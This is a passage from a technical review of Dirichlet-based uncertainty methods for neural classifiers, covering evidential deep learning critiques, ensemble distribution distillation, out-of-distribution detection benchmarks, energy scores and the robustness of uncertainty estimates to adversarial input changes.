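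The theory only partly supports even the ranking. For the losses that the formula covers, the strength that minimises the loss is the same for every familiar input, so u cannot distinguish common kinds of input from rare ones. Someone choosing which inputs to label next would want that distinction. The loss does push the evidence up on the training data, and a network may well generalise in a way that leaves it lower elsewhere, but only experiments can establish whether this happens.

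A second defence is that EDL is a useful heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) attributes this argument to Meinert and colleagues, who recommend treating EDL's output as a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not an exact measurement. The paper applies EDL to clicks on search results. Its model estimates how likely users are to examine each position in a ranking and how attractive they find each item, and outputs a Beta distribution (a two-class Dirichlet) for each of these probabilities.

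They accept that the critique applies to their method, which maximises the likelihood of the observed clicks averaged over the Beta distributions. This average cannot exceed the likelihood at the single best set of probabilities, so complete certainty about that set is optimal. They nevertheless report that their model captures epistemic uncertainty on unseen data, and describe an entropy penalty as a common heuristic in evidential deep learning.

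Stopping the training early could have a similar effect to such a penalty. In the experiment by Jürgens and colleagues, the parameters kept growing for thousands of epochs, so an earlier stop would have left them smaller. Evidence may also grow faster for inputs with many similar training examples, because those examples contribute to more of the updates. If so, the evidence from a network whose training stopped early would still roughly reflect how much similar training data there was for each input.

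This plausibly explains how a loss with the wrong optimum can still produce useful scores, but the theoretical objection still stands. If so, the size of u would depend on the learning rate and the number of epochs as well as the data. A user would have to recheck the scores after changing any of these, because the loss does not ensure that the scores keep their meaning.

The third defence is that EDL's objective has a sound Bayesian derivation. Liu and colleagues derive it from their tempered Bayesian update, in which each example's label counts as τ observations. Tang and colleagues derive VI-EDL similarly.

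The derivation is valid, but it starts from the same per-example target as Shen and colleagues' theorem, with τ in place of ν. It also treats each training example as a separate inference problem, with its own prior and label. A Bayesian estimating a coin's probability of heads would combine all the tosses. In this derivation, each toss produces its own posterior and the network learns a compromise between them, so the result doesn't depend on the number of tosses.

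Bengs and colleagues had already discussed this connection in 2022. They noted that a known result in Bayesian statistics justifies using a loss plus a KL penalty to update beliefs. They found the approach appealing but explained why it fails when each example has its own prior. The later derivations therefore show where the losses come from but do not resolve this objection.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that u does not vanish with unlimited data, and they say this is consistent with the critiques. They interpret u as distributional uncertainty, which concerns whether an input resembles the training data, and assign epistemic uncertainty to the network's weights. On this interpretation, a constant u on familiar inputs is not a fault, but u has to be higher on unfamiliar inputs. The derivation does not ensure that it will be, because its objective is defined only on labelled training examples.

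## Distilling several networks into one Dirichlet output

M classifiers give M probability vectors for each input, which can be treated as samples from a second-order distribution. The variation among these samples provides information about the distribution's spread that a single label per input does not. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019) train a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the distribution of these samples.

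In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate one or more "teacher" networks. Ordinary distillation of an ensemble trains the student only on the teachers' average prediction, which discards information about how much they disagreed. Ensemble Distribution Distillation also trains the student to capture that disagreement.

### The objective

The method first trains M classifiers and records their predictions p^(1), …, p^(M) for each training input. The student outputs α_k = exp(z_k) and maximizes the likelihood of those predictions under its Dirichlet. Its loss for one input is the average of −ln Dir(p^(m); α) over the M classifiers, or

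L = sum over k of ln Γ(α_k) − ln Γ(S) − sum over k of (α_k − 1) × (average of ln p_k)

The labels do not appear in this loss, so the student can also learn from unlabelled inputs.

In the earlier example, one toss per coin could not distinguish a bag of varied coins from a bag of fair ones. Distillation is like reading each coin's probability of heads directly. The readings spread from 0 to 1 for the varied coins and all equal 0.5 for the fair ones, so the likelihood is highest for a flat distribution in the first case and a spike at 0.5 in the second.

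With many classifiers, maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence from the distribution of their predictions to the student's Dirichlet. Forward KL favours a wide output, which was a problem in Prior Networks, but here the student should learn this width.

Suppose three models each give their highest probability to a different one of three classes. Their average prediction is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in every row of the table, and S comes from the best-fitting Dirichlet.

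| Predictions of the three models | S | Average entropy of the predictions | Expected entropy of the Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 106 | 1.089 | 1.089 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 7.5 | 0.950 | 0.977 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.4 | 0.639 | 0.788 |

The strength falls as the models move apart. In the last row each parameter is 0.81, below EDL's minimum of 1.

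If all three models made the same prediction, the likelihood would keep rising as S grew, so the best S would be infinite. Teachers that disagree too little therefore produce an over-confident student. Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, point out that many modern image classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves little disagreement to distil. Malinin and colleagues also note that the student normally learns from the ensemble's training inputs, where the models usually disagree less than on new inputs.

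Confident teachers also make optimization difficult, because their predictions lie near the corners of the triangle while the student's Dirichlet starts near the centre. Malinin and colleagues bring the two closer by dividing both the student's and the teachers' logits by a temperature T. With T = 5, a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) softens to about (0.56, 0.22, 0.22). They then lower the temperature to 1 during training. They found this step essential on image data.

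### What makes the classifiers differ

The student can only learn the disagreement its teachers show, so the meaning of S depends on why the teachers differ. Researchers have mainly varied the teachers through random initialization, dropout and resampled training data.

Malinin and colleagues initialized each network randomly, as in any deep ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the order of the training data usually varies too. Disagreement between the members shows where the data allow several different solutions, but not how those solutions would change with a different training set.

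For the coin with 7 heads in 10 tosses, every fully trained network gives heads a probability of 0.7, whatever its initial weights. The ensemble therefore has no spread, whether it was trained on 10 tosses or 10,000. Image classifiers are less constrained on inputs between their training examples, so their predictions there do depend on the initial weights.

Fathullah and Gales's method, S2D, trains a single network instead of an ensemble. It multiplies the features entering the network's last layer by random noise with mean 1, a form of dropout. Repeating this M times gives M softmax predictions, which serve as the teacher and are trained on the labels with cross-entropy. The same layer without noise outputs the student's Dirichlet, and a second loss term pulls this towards a Dirichlet fitted to the noisy predictions. Only the last layer has to run M times, so S2D adds little computation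 to training.

All the noisy predictions start from the same features, so they can't disagree about anything the earlier layers have discarded. If those layers give a fox the features of a cat, most of the predictions will probably be "cat". The designer also chooses the range of the noise, so the spread of the predictions doesn't directly depend on the amount of training data.

Shen and colleagues propose Bootstrap Distillation, which varies the training data between classifiers. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training set, train a classifier on each, and distil the classifiers with the same likelihood loss. The method follows the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, but uses subsets of one training set in place of many independent training sets.

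For the coin, taking 8 of the 10 tosses at random gives a proportion of heads with a standard deviation of 0.076, which falls to 0.0023 with 10,000 tosses. The standard deviation shrinks at the right rate but is only about half that of the reference distribution, because any two subsets share most of their tosses. A Dirichlet with the same mean and variance would have S = 35 after 10 tosses and about 40,000 after 10,000, roughly four times the number of observations. A standard bootstrap, which draws 10 tosses from the 10 with replacement, would give a standard deviation of 0.145 and match the reference.

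Resampling cannot add information that the training set lacks. If the set contains no foxes, the classifiers will disagree about a fox only if they happen to extrapolate differently. If annotators labelled every fox "dog", the classifiers will agree on the wrong answer. Shen and colleagues state the assumption behind all these methods, that the classifiers should come to agree on familiar inputs as data accumulate while still disagreeing on unfamiliar ones, but the training procedure does not guarantee this disagreement.

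*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) applies distillation to language models, fitting a Dirichlet student to a teacher's weighted predictions across several prompts. Variation between prompts shows how sensitive the teacher is to the phrasing of a question, which is different from how much relevant training data it had.

### Uncertainty, training data and the number of models

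When Shen and colleagues repeated their data-size experiment with Bootstrap Distillation, mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew, whereas it had stayed almost constant for the other Dirichlet networks.

Epistemic uncertainty should behave this way, but the experiment tests only the direction of the change, not the size of the uncertainty. As in the coin example, S can grow in proportion to the data and still be four times too large. Shen and colleagues leave a full theoretical analysis to future work.

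When they increased the number of classifiers from 5 to 100, detection of unfamiliar inputs improved, particularly for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Five predictions give a poor estimate of spread. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 70%, compared with 14% for 100 predictions. The student can average out some of this noise across similar inputs.

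With 100 classifiers, Bootstrap Distillation takes 101 training runs to produce one network, which then makes each prediction in a single pass. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the network will run. Memory need not limit the number of models distilled. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) adapts the likelihood loss to about 100,000 models sampled from a Bayesian posterior, without storing them all.

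### Training with many classes

The likelihood loss becomes very hard to minimize when there are many classes. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, trace this to the classes with tiny probabilities. The gradient for logit k is

α_k × (ψ(α_k) − ψ(S) − average of ln p_k)

Suppose a student with 1,000 classes starts from the flat Dirichlet, and the teachers give the first class a probability of 0.9999 and divide the rest equally. The gradient is about −7.5 for the first class and 8.6 for each of the other 999, so training concentrates on modelling differences between tiny probabilities. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradients would be about −1 and 0.001.

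Ryabinin and colleagues replace the individual predictions with one "proxy" Dirichlet per input. Its parameters are

β_k = 1 + β_0 × (average of p_k)

β_0 = (K − 1) / (2 × sum over k of (average of p_k) × (ln(average of p_k) − average of ln p_k))

The student then minimizes the reverse KL divergence to this proxy. In the situation above, with a proxy of strength 100,000 and without the added 1, the gradient for the first class is about 1,600 times the gradient for each other class. Forward KL to the same proxy would still have the original problem.

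The proxy has the same form as EDL's α_k = e_k + 1, and its evidence measures agreement between models. For the three rows of the earlier table, the total evidence β_0 is 106, 6.9 and 2.0, which gives u = 0.03, 0.30 and 0.61. The added 1 stabilizes training but brings back the strong flat prior that Chen and colleagues criticized.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and on English–German translation, where each output token comes from a vocabulary of 40,000. The original loss did not begin to converge on either task. With the proxy, the ImageNet student reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for a single network, 79.0% for the ensemble of ten and 77.0% for ordinary distillation.

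The difficulty can arise with far fewer classes. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) distilled five networks that identify web services from encrypted traffic. The likelihood loss was unstable with 102 classes, so he switched to the proxy method and capped the target strength at 10,000. Earlier papers had reported that distilled students estimated uncertainty as well as their ensembles or better, but Abbasi reports worse estimates after distillation.

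### Where the student and the ensemble part

The loss compares the student with its teachers only on the inputs used for distillation, so the student may not match them on other inputs. Malinin and colleagues showed this on two-dimensional data with three spiral-shaped classes. They distilled an ensemble of 100 networks into a student with an error rate of 12.5%, compared with 12.4% for the ensemble. But the student had patches of low epistemic uncertainty far from the training data.

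They fixed this by adding a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. Nobody has to decide which of the extra inputs are outliers, as they would with a Prior Network. If the ensemble is confident about some of the extra inputs, the student learns to be confident about them too.

The ImageNet experiment shows how much can be lost without such inputs. Ryabinin and colleagues scored ImageNet-O, a difficult set of unfamiliar images, by disagreement. The ensemble achieved an AUROC of 62.7%, the proxy Dirichlets computed from its predictions achieved 62.9%, and the student trained to output those proxies achieved only 53.2%. Reducing the ensemble to a Dirichlet therefore did not lower the AUROC here. The drop came from the student's failure to predict the right Dirichlet for new images.

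The shape of the Dirichlet can still distort the uncertainty values. In the last row of the earlier table, the fitted Dirichlet has a higher expected entropy than the three predictions, so some of their disagreement appears as aleatoric uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues saw a similar effect on unfamiliar images, where the student's uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's. They suggest that the ensemble's predictions may form several clusters or a crescent, and that forward KL covers them by making the Dirichlet too wide. The higher uncertainty did not harm the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images.

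*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) likewise argues that the predictions of deep networks rarely follow a Dirichlet. Under a Dirichlet, two inputs with the same mean and strength must also have the same covariances between classes, even if the models disagree about the two inputs in different ways. Malinin and colleagues suggest using a mixture of Dirichlets instead, and the flexible Dirichlet described earlier is one such mixture. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) replaces the Dirichlet with a latent factor model, and *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) replaces it with sets of probability vectors.

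An ensemble's predictions can also be turned into a Dirichlet without training a student. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) run the whole ensemble on each new input and choose the Dirichlet that matches the mean and variance of the ensemble's predictions. For a class with mean m and variance v, this requires S = m(1 − m)/v − 1. In the three rows of the earlier table, S would be 99, 5.3 and 1.0. These values are close to the maximum-likelihood values when the models agree and lower when they disagree. An optional second step refines the fit by maximum likelihood.

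Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that their method gives more stable estimates than EDL, and better results when the classifier abstains on its most uncertain inputs. The method has no student network whose outputs could differ from the ensemble's on unfamiliar inputs, but every prediction again requires M passes.

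## How reliably the outputs detect out-of-distribution inputs

Most detection results so far come from each method's own developers, who chose the networks, training settings and baselines. Shen and colleagues ran the same tests on nine Dirichlet networks, including their own, Bootstrap Distillation, so the comparison is independent only for the other eight.

### One test for nine methods

They trained every method separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the official code where it existed, and averaged the results over five runs. All the methods used the same base network, which reduced each image to a short feature vector, usually of 6 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 12 for CIFAR-100. The last layers computed the Dirichlet parameters from this vector.

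The unfamiliar inputs were house numbers from SVHN, pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, and familiar test images that Shen and colleagues corrupted by blurring them, shuffling their pixels or changing their contrast. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mutual information as the score.

| Method | SVHN | Clothes | Tiny-ImageNet | Corrupted |
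|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Fisher-weighted EDL | 91.3 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Ensemble Distribution Distillation | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
| S2D | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
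| Bootstrap Distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Belief Matching did better on every set than the three methods that use outliers or a density estimate, though it uses neither. EDL also did much better in Shen and colleagues' tests than in other groups' tests, where its AUROC on SVHN was 75.2% (Carlotti and colleagues) and 80.4% (Tang and colleagues). Shen and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty (λ = 0.0001), which may explain part of the difference.

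The Natural Posterior Network's AUROC of 17.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network was usually more uncertain about the familiar photographs than about the house numbers. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 82.2%, but a user would need examples of unfamiliar inputs to know to do this.

With differential entropy as the score, the same network achieved 67.0%. The two scores can disagree when a network outputs more evidence for unfamiliar images but spreads it over several classes, as they did for Dir(100, 100, 100) and Dir(100, 1, 1). For the other eight methods, switching scores changed the AUROC on SVHN by at most 5 points.

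Detection was much worse for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The next table covers the eight methods that other groups developed.

| Method | SVHN | Clothes | Tiny-ImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 68.7 | 74.8 | 73.7 | 50.5 |
| Fisher-weighted EDL | 71.3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 54.8 |
| Belief Matching | 71.5 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 64.8 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 74.8 | 73.1 | 61.6 | 72.9 |
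| Posterior Network | 75.9 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 56.4 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 53.2 |
| Ensemble Distribution Distillation | 78.1 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| S2D | 62.1 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 31.6 |

EDL's AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.2% to 68.7%, although the SVHN images were the same, and its classification accuracy fell from 89.9% to 62.9%. These classifiers were fairly weak, perhaps because 12 features are too few to separate 100 classes. By comparison, Pandey and Yu's softmax network reached about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

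Shen and colleagues conclude that distilling an ensemble or a set of bootstrap models has a clear advantage, especially on CIFAR-100. Those two students were also the most accurate classifiers on that dataset, at 65.0% and 65.4%, compared with 54% to 63% for the rest, so better features may account for some of that advantage.

### Different-looking and similar images

In the CIFAR-10 table, seven of the nine methods score lowest on Tiny-ImageNet. EDL detects house numbers with an AUROC of 96.2% but Tiny-ImageNet with only 86.3%. Many Tiny-ImageNet photographs resemble CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, whereas house numbers, clothes and images with shuffled pixels look nothing like them. Some Tiny-ImageNet photographs even show cats, dogs and cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so a network that is confident about one of these may be right, even though the test counts it as a failure.

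This pattern does not hold when the training data is CIFAR-100. EDL did better on Tiny-ImageNet than on house numbers, and its 50.5% on corrupted images is no better than guessing. The network may therefore fail to detect inputs that look obviously different to a person.

A method's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is also a poor guide to how well it detects its own mistakes. When Shen and colleagues used the largest mean probability to find misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the nine methods' AUROCs ranged only from 86.4%, for the Natural Posterior Network, to 90.4%.

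### Batch normalization and collapsed features

Malinin and Gales had reported an AUROC of 98.2% for their reverse-KL Prior Network on SVHN, whereas Shen and colleagues obtained 72.6% with the same training data and outliers. Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicts to batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using their mean and spread within the current batch of inputs. They trained Prior Networks on VGG-16 and ResNet with and without batch normalization layers and found that removing the layers improved detection.

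They do not explain the mechanism. Outliers may shift the batch statistics during training, so the network processes familiar images differently once the outliers are gone. Large image networks usually include batch normalization, so training on outliers is harder to add to an existing design.

Posterior Networks have a different weakness. Shen and colleagues trained one with only two latent features so they could plot them. The density model correctly gave high uncertainty in the empty parts of the latent space. But the encoder mapped unfamiliar images into the same region as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse, so the unfamiliar images received low uncertainty.

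Two features leave very little room to keep images apart, so the plot exaggerates how often feature collapse would happen in practice. With six features, the Posterior Network still detected house numbers with an AUROC of 94.4%. Feature collapse also affects ordinary classifiers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that center loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a single point, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

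### Total evidence as an energy score

The theory in an earlier section implied that most Dirichlet losses do not measure how much a network has learned, yet several of these networks detect unfamiliar images well. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detectors. The energy of an input is a single number computed from all the logits of an ordinary classifier. *TriScore* (2026) gives the standard formula, which dates from 2020. Without its optional temperature setting, it is

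E = −ln( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

Low energy indicates a familiar input. For a Dirichlet network with α_k = exp(z_k), the logarithm of the total strength is

ln S = ln( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

So E = −ln S, and ranking inputs by low strength is the same as ranking them by high energy. EDL uses other activation functions, but its total evidence is still a sum that grows with the logits.

The training methods are also similar. An energy detector can work with an existing classifier, or it can learn from outliers. For that purpose, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on photographs of plant diseases, uses the loss

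average over training examples of max(0, E − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E)²

The loss pushes the energy of familiar inputs below the margin m_in and the energy of outliers above m_out. A reverse-KL Prior Network has a similar effect through its target Dirichlets. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the target strength is 10,010 for a familiar input and 10 for an outlier, which correspond to energies of −9.2 and −2.3.

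The parallel is weaker for EDL and Belief Matching, which train without outliers.

To test whether the Dirichlet loss matters, Shen and colleagues replaced it with a plain squared error on the logarithms of the parameters:

sum over k of (ln α_k − ln(1 + y_k / λ))²

Out-of-distribution detection on real images was about as good as with the original losses. This supports the view that the Dirichlet distribution is mainly a computational convenience.

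The replacement behaves differently from reverse KL when labels are mixed, because it averages logarithms. If an input's labels are split evenly between two classes, its best output is about 100 for each of those classes and 1 for the rest. With ten classes, the strength is then about 208, compared with 10,010 for a clearly labelled input. The network would therefore treat ambiguous inputs as fairly unfamiliar, which reverse KL avoids. The experiment would hardly reveal this, because CIFAR labels are mostly clear.

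Shen and colleagues also trained the networks on three clusters of points in a plane. Belief Matching could not distinguish the region containing data from the empty space around it, although it had the highest AUROC on SVHN in the CIFAR-10 test. Belief Matching uses the same loss in both cases, so its success with photographs must depend on how image networks respond to unfamiliar input.

The energy interpretation also explains why λ matters for detection. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that smaller values generally gave a higher average AUROC over the four unfamiliar sets. A smaller λ raises the target strength for familiar inputs, which moves the target further from the flat Dirichlet. But it also pushes u towards zero on those inputs, however much training data there is.

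### Detectors for ordinary classifiers

If total evidence works as an energy score, an ordinary classifier might detect out-of-distribution inputs just as well without special training. Shen and colleagues did not compare against one. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the cross-entropy loss, so energy works as a score only if a trained network happens to give familiar inputs larger logits.

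*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found that energy detected unfamiliar plant photographs better than the largest softmax probability did, using the same trained classifier. *TriScore* describes energy as stronger than softmax confidence in many large-scale settings, but notes that some classes have larger logits than others regardless of the input. It corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit.

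Another simple score is the largest logit, z_max. A short calculation shows how it relates to the other two. Let

r = ln( sum over k of exp(z_k − z_max) )

which is close to zero when one class dominates and grows when other classes have similar logits. Then

−E = z_max + r

ln(largest softmax probability) = −r

Energy therefore counts competition between classes as a sign of familiarity, softmax confidence counts it as a sign of doubt, and the largest logit ignores it. Three sets of logits show the effect:

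| Logits | Energy E | Largest logit | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0) | −8.00 | 8 | 0.999 |
| (8, 8, 0) | −8.69 | 8 | 0.500 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −1.55 | 1 | 0.576 |

If the second row is a familiar but ambiguous image and the third is an unfamiliar one, energy and the largest logit both identify the unfamiliar image. But softmax confidence is lowest for the ambiguous one.

The best score depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three scores on several architectures. The largest softmax probability worked best on ResNet-50d, energy on MobileNetV3, and the largest logit on Swin Transformer.

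Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, without using the logits. The Mahalanobis detector models each class's features as a Gaussian and measures the distance to the nearest class centre, adjusted for the spread of the features. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector uses the distance to the closest training examples.

*Open Horizons* (2025) tested energy and both distances on three pretrained networks. Energy was the best score on ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 64.6%, and on ConvNeXt-Tiny, with 70.6%. The distances did poorly on both. On CLIP, a larger model trained on images and their captions, a distance score came first with 88.0%, followed by energy with 87.5%. Switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP raised the AUROC for energy by about 23 points, much more than the half-point difference between the best two scores on CLIP.

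*CORE* (2026) also found that scores based on logits were the most consistent across architectures. It explains that the Mahalanobis distance needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, which becomes unreliable when there are many features. With the kNN detector, a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of a very large number of inputs, so an unfamiliar input close to one of these examples looks familiar.

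These results cannot be compared directly with those of Shen and colleagues, because the data sets and networks differ. They do set a standard for EDL: if detection is the reason for using it, it should detect more out-of-distribution inputs than energy does on the same network. Existing comparisons do not show that EDL has a large advantage over ordinary networks. Pandey and Yu's repaired network beat softmax confidence by 1.6 points, and in Carlotti and colleagues' tests EDL did much worse than an ensemble of ordinary networks.

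### Unknown particles and ambiguous ones

In particle physics, anomaly detection could help find undiscovered particles. *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification* (Khot, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies EDL to jets, which are narrow sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. The classifier is trained to identify the particle that started each jet.

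The main data set for this test, JetNet, has 880,000 simulated jets in five classes: light quarks, gluons, top quarks, W bosons and Z bosons. Some classes were left out of the training data to imitate unknown particles, and the test was whether the uncertainty u was higher for jets from those classes. EDL was compared with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent, with λ again standing for the final strength of the KL penalty.

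| Classes removed | EDL, λ = 0 | EDL, λ = 0.1 | EDL, λ = 0.5 | EDL, λ = 1 | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 38.0 | 70.1 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| W and Z | 82.4 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Top, W and Z | 38.6 | 71.3 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 69.3 |

The ensemble beat every version of EDL that used a penalty, though it took ten times as long to make predictions. The paper gives the ensemble the same accuracy and AUROC in the last two rows, so one of those rows may contain a misprint.

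Without a penalty, EDL was the best method when the W and Z bosons were missing and worse than guessing in the other two cases. Khot and colleagues distrust the good result because all the values of u were close to zero and seemed noisy. The best λ also differed between the three cases, and someone looking for an unknown particle would have no examples to use in choosing it.

Khot and colleagues trace EDL's difficulty to the close similarity between quark and gluon jets. The network gave a high u to jets from the missing classes, but also to many of these familiar jets, because it could not tell the two classes apart. This agrees with the theory that a high u minimizes the 2018 loss for thoroughly ambiguous inputs. A user who sees a high u therefore cannot tell whether the jet is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

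The same property helps identify likely mistakes. When Khot and colleagues trained on all five classes and used u to find misclassified jets, EDL with λ = 0.1 had an AUROC of 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for the ensemble. On a larger set with ten classes, the figures were 84.2% and 78.2%. But they scored the ensemble by the spread of its predictions, which measures disagreement. Using the confidence of the average prediction might have caught more mistakes, so the comparison may overstate EDL's advantage.

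Their results also suggest that the best penalty depends on the purpose. On all five classes, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 improved detection of mistakes from 81.1% to 82.2% but lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 79.0%. They recommend a small, nonzero penalty for most uses.

### Small changes that mislead the uncertainty

The inputs in all these tests were not altered to mislead the network. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested EDL, the Posterior Network, the reverse-KL Prior Network and Ensemble Distribution Distillation on inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes. They used two image datasets and two tabular datasets, with differential entropy as the main score.

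The size of each change is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the image would change each value by 0.009, which a person would not notice.

One experiment altered either the familiar images to look unfamiliar to the network or the unfamiliar images to look familiar. The table gives the AUC-PR (%) for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

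| Method | No change | CIFAR-10 changed by 0.1 | CIFAR-10 changed by 0.5 | SVHN changed by 0.1 | SVHN changed by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |
| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| Ensemble Distribution Distillation | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |

For larger changes, several scores level off at 15.4%. If that is the lowest possible value on this test, random guessing would score about 28%, and a change of 0.5 was enough to bring most of the networks below that.

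Another experiment tested whether high uncertainty could identify images that had been changed with the aim of altering the predicted class. EDL scored between 42% and 49% for changes of every size, no better than the 50% or so expected from guessing. The Posterior Network scored 66.9% for changes of 0.2 but only 31.2% for changes of 4. It was worse at detecting larger changes, even though they took the image further from the original.

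The Posterior Network did better on Sensorless Drive, the set of motor measurements. It detected changes of size 4 with an AUC-PR of 99.0%, while the other three networks scored between 34% and 54%. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that density estimates work better on tables of measurements than on images.

They also report that uncertainty stops indicating which predictions are correct. For EDL on CIFAR-10, the AUC-PR for this task fell from 97.9% on unchanged images to 10.2% after changes of 0.5. This drop probably overstates the failure. The high initial score suggests that correct predictions are the positive class, so random guessing would have an AUC-PR equal to the network's accuracy. Since the changes make most predictions wrong, the AUC-PR would fall steeply even if uncertainty still separated correct from incorrect predictions fairly well.

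The study shows that Dirichlet networks are easy to mislead, a weakness they share with other neural networks. It includes no ordinary classifiers or ensembles, so it is not evidence that Dirichlet networks are easier to mislead than these.

Kopetzki and colleagues then tried to make the networks more robust by adding altered examples to the training data. Some were altered to change the predicted class, some to change the uncertainty, and others only had random noise added. To test robustness without relying on particular attacks, they added noise to many copies of each test image and took the majority decision on whether it was familiar. If the majority is large enough, this guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size can reverse the decision.

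The table shows the percentage of images that had a correct decision with such a guarantee, at the lowest noise level.

| Method | Normal training, CIFAR-10 | Normal training, SVHN | Noise training, CIFAR-10 | Noise training, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |
| Posterior Network | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
| Reverse-KL Prior Network | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| Ensemble Distribution Distillation | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |

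Training with noise clearly helped EDL and the distilled network and gave the Posterior Network a much better balance between the two sets. With noise training, the Prior Network went from accepting most images as familiar to rejecting nearly all of them.

Training on deliberately harmful changes was less successful. For EDL at the same noise level, the share of images with a guaranteed but wrong decision was 43.0% after normal training and 39.5% after noise training, compared with 68.3% after training on class-altering changes and 61.2% after training on uncertainty-altering ones. At the highest noise level, EDL networks trained on uncertainty-altering changes correctly rejected 99.8% of the house numbers but accepted only 1.0% of the CIFAR-10 images.

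## Whether the outputs are calibrated

Detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking them correctly by uncertainty, but many other uses require accurate uncertainty values. For a Dirichlet output, "calibrated uncertainty" can refer to the mean, the ranking or the spread. The mean is calibrated if α_k / S matches observed frequencies. The ranking is informative if predictions with higher uncertainty are wrong more often. The spread is calibrated if the width of the Dirichlet matches how far the true class probabilities lie from its mean.

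A network's output can have a calibrated mean but a badly wrong spread. Suppose a network gives the same output for 1,000 blurred photographs. For half of them, 90% of people would say "cat", and for the other half only 30% would, but the network has not learned to tell the two groups apart. If one person labels each photograph, about 600 of the labels will be "cat". If the network's output is Dir(60, 40) for (cat, not cat), its mean of 0.6 is therefore calibrated. But its standard deviation is 0.049, which implies that nearly all the true probabilities lie between 0.5 and 0.7, when each is actually either 0.3 or 0.9.

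A Dirichlet with a mean of 0.6 and the correct standard deviation of 0.3 would be about Dir(1, 0.67). EDL cannot output parameters below 1, so its widest output with that mean is Dir(1.5, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.26.

### How the prior lowers confidence

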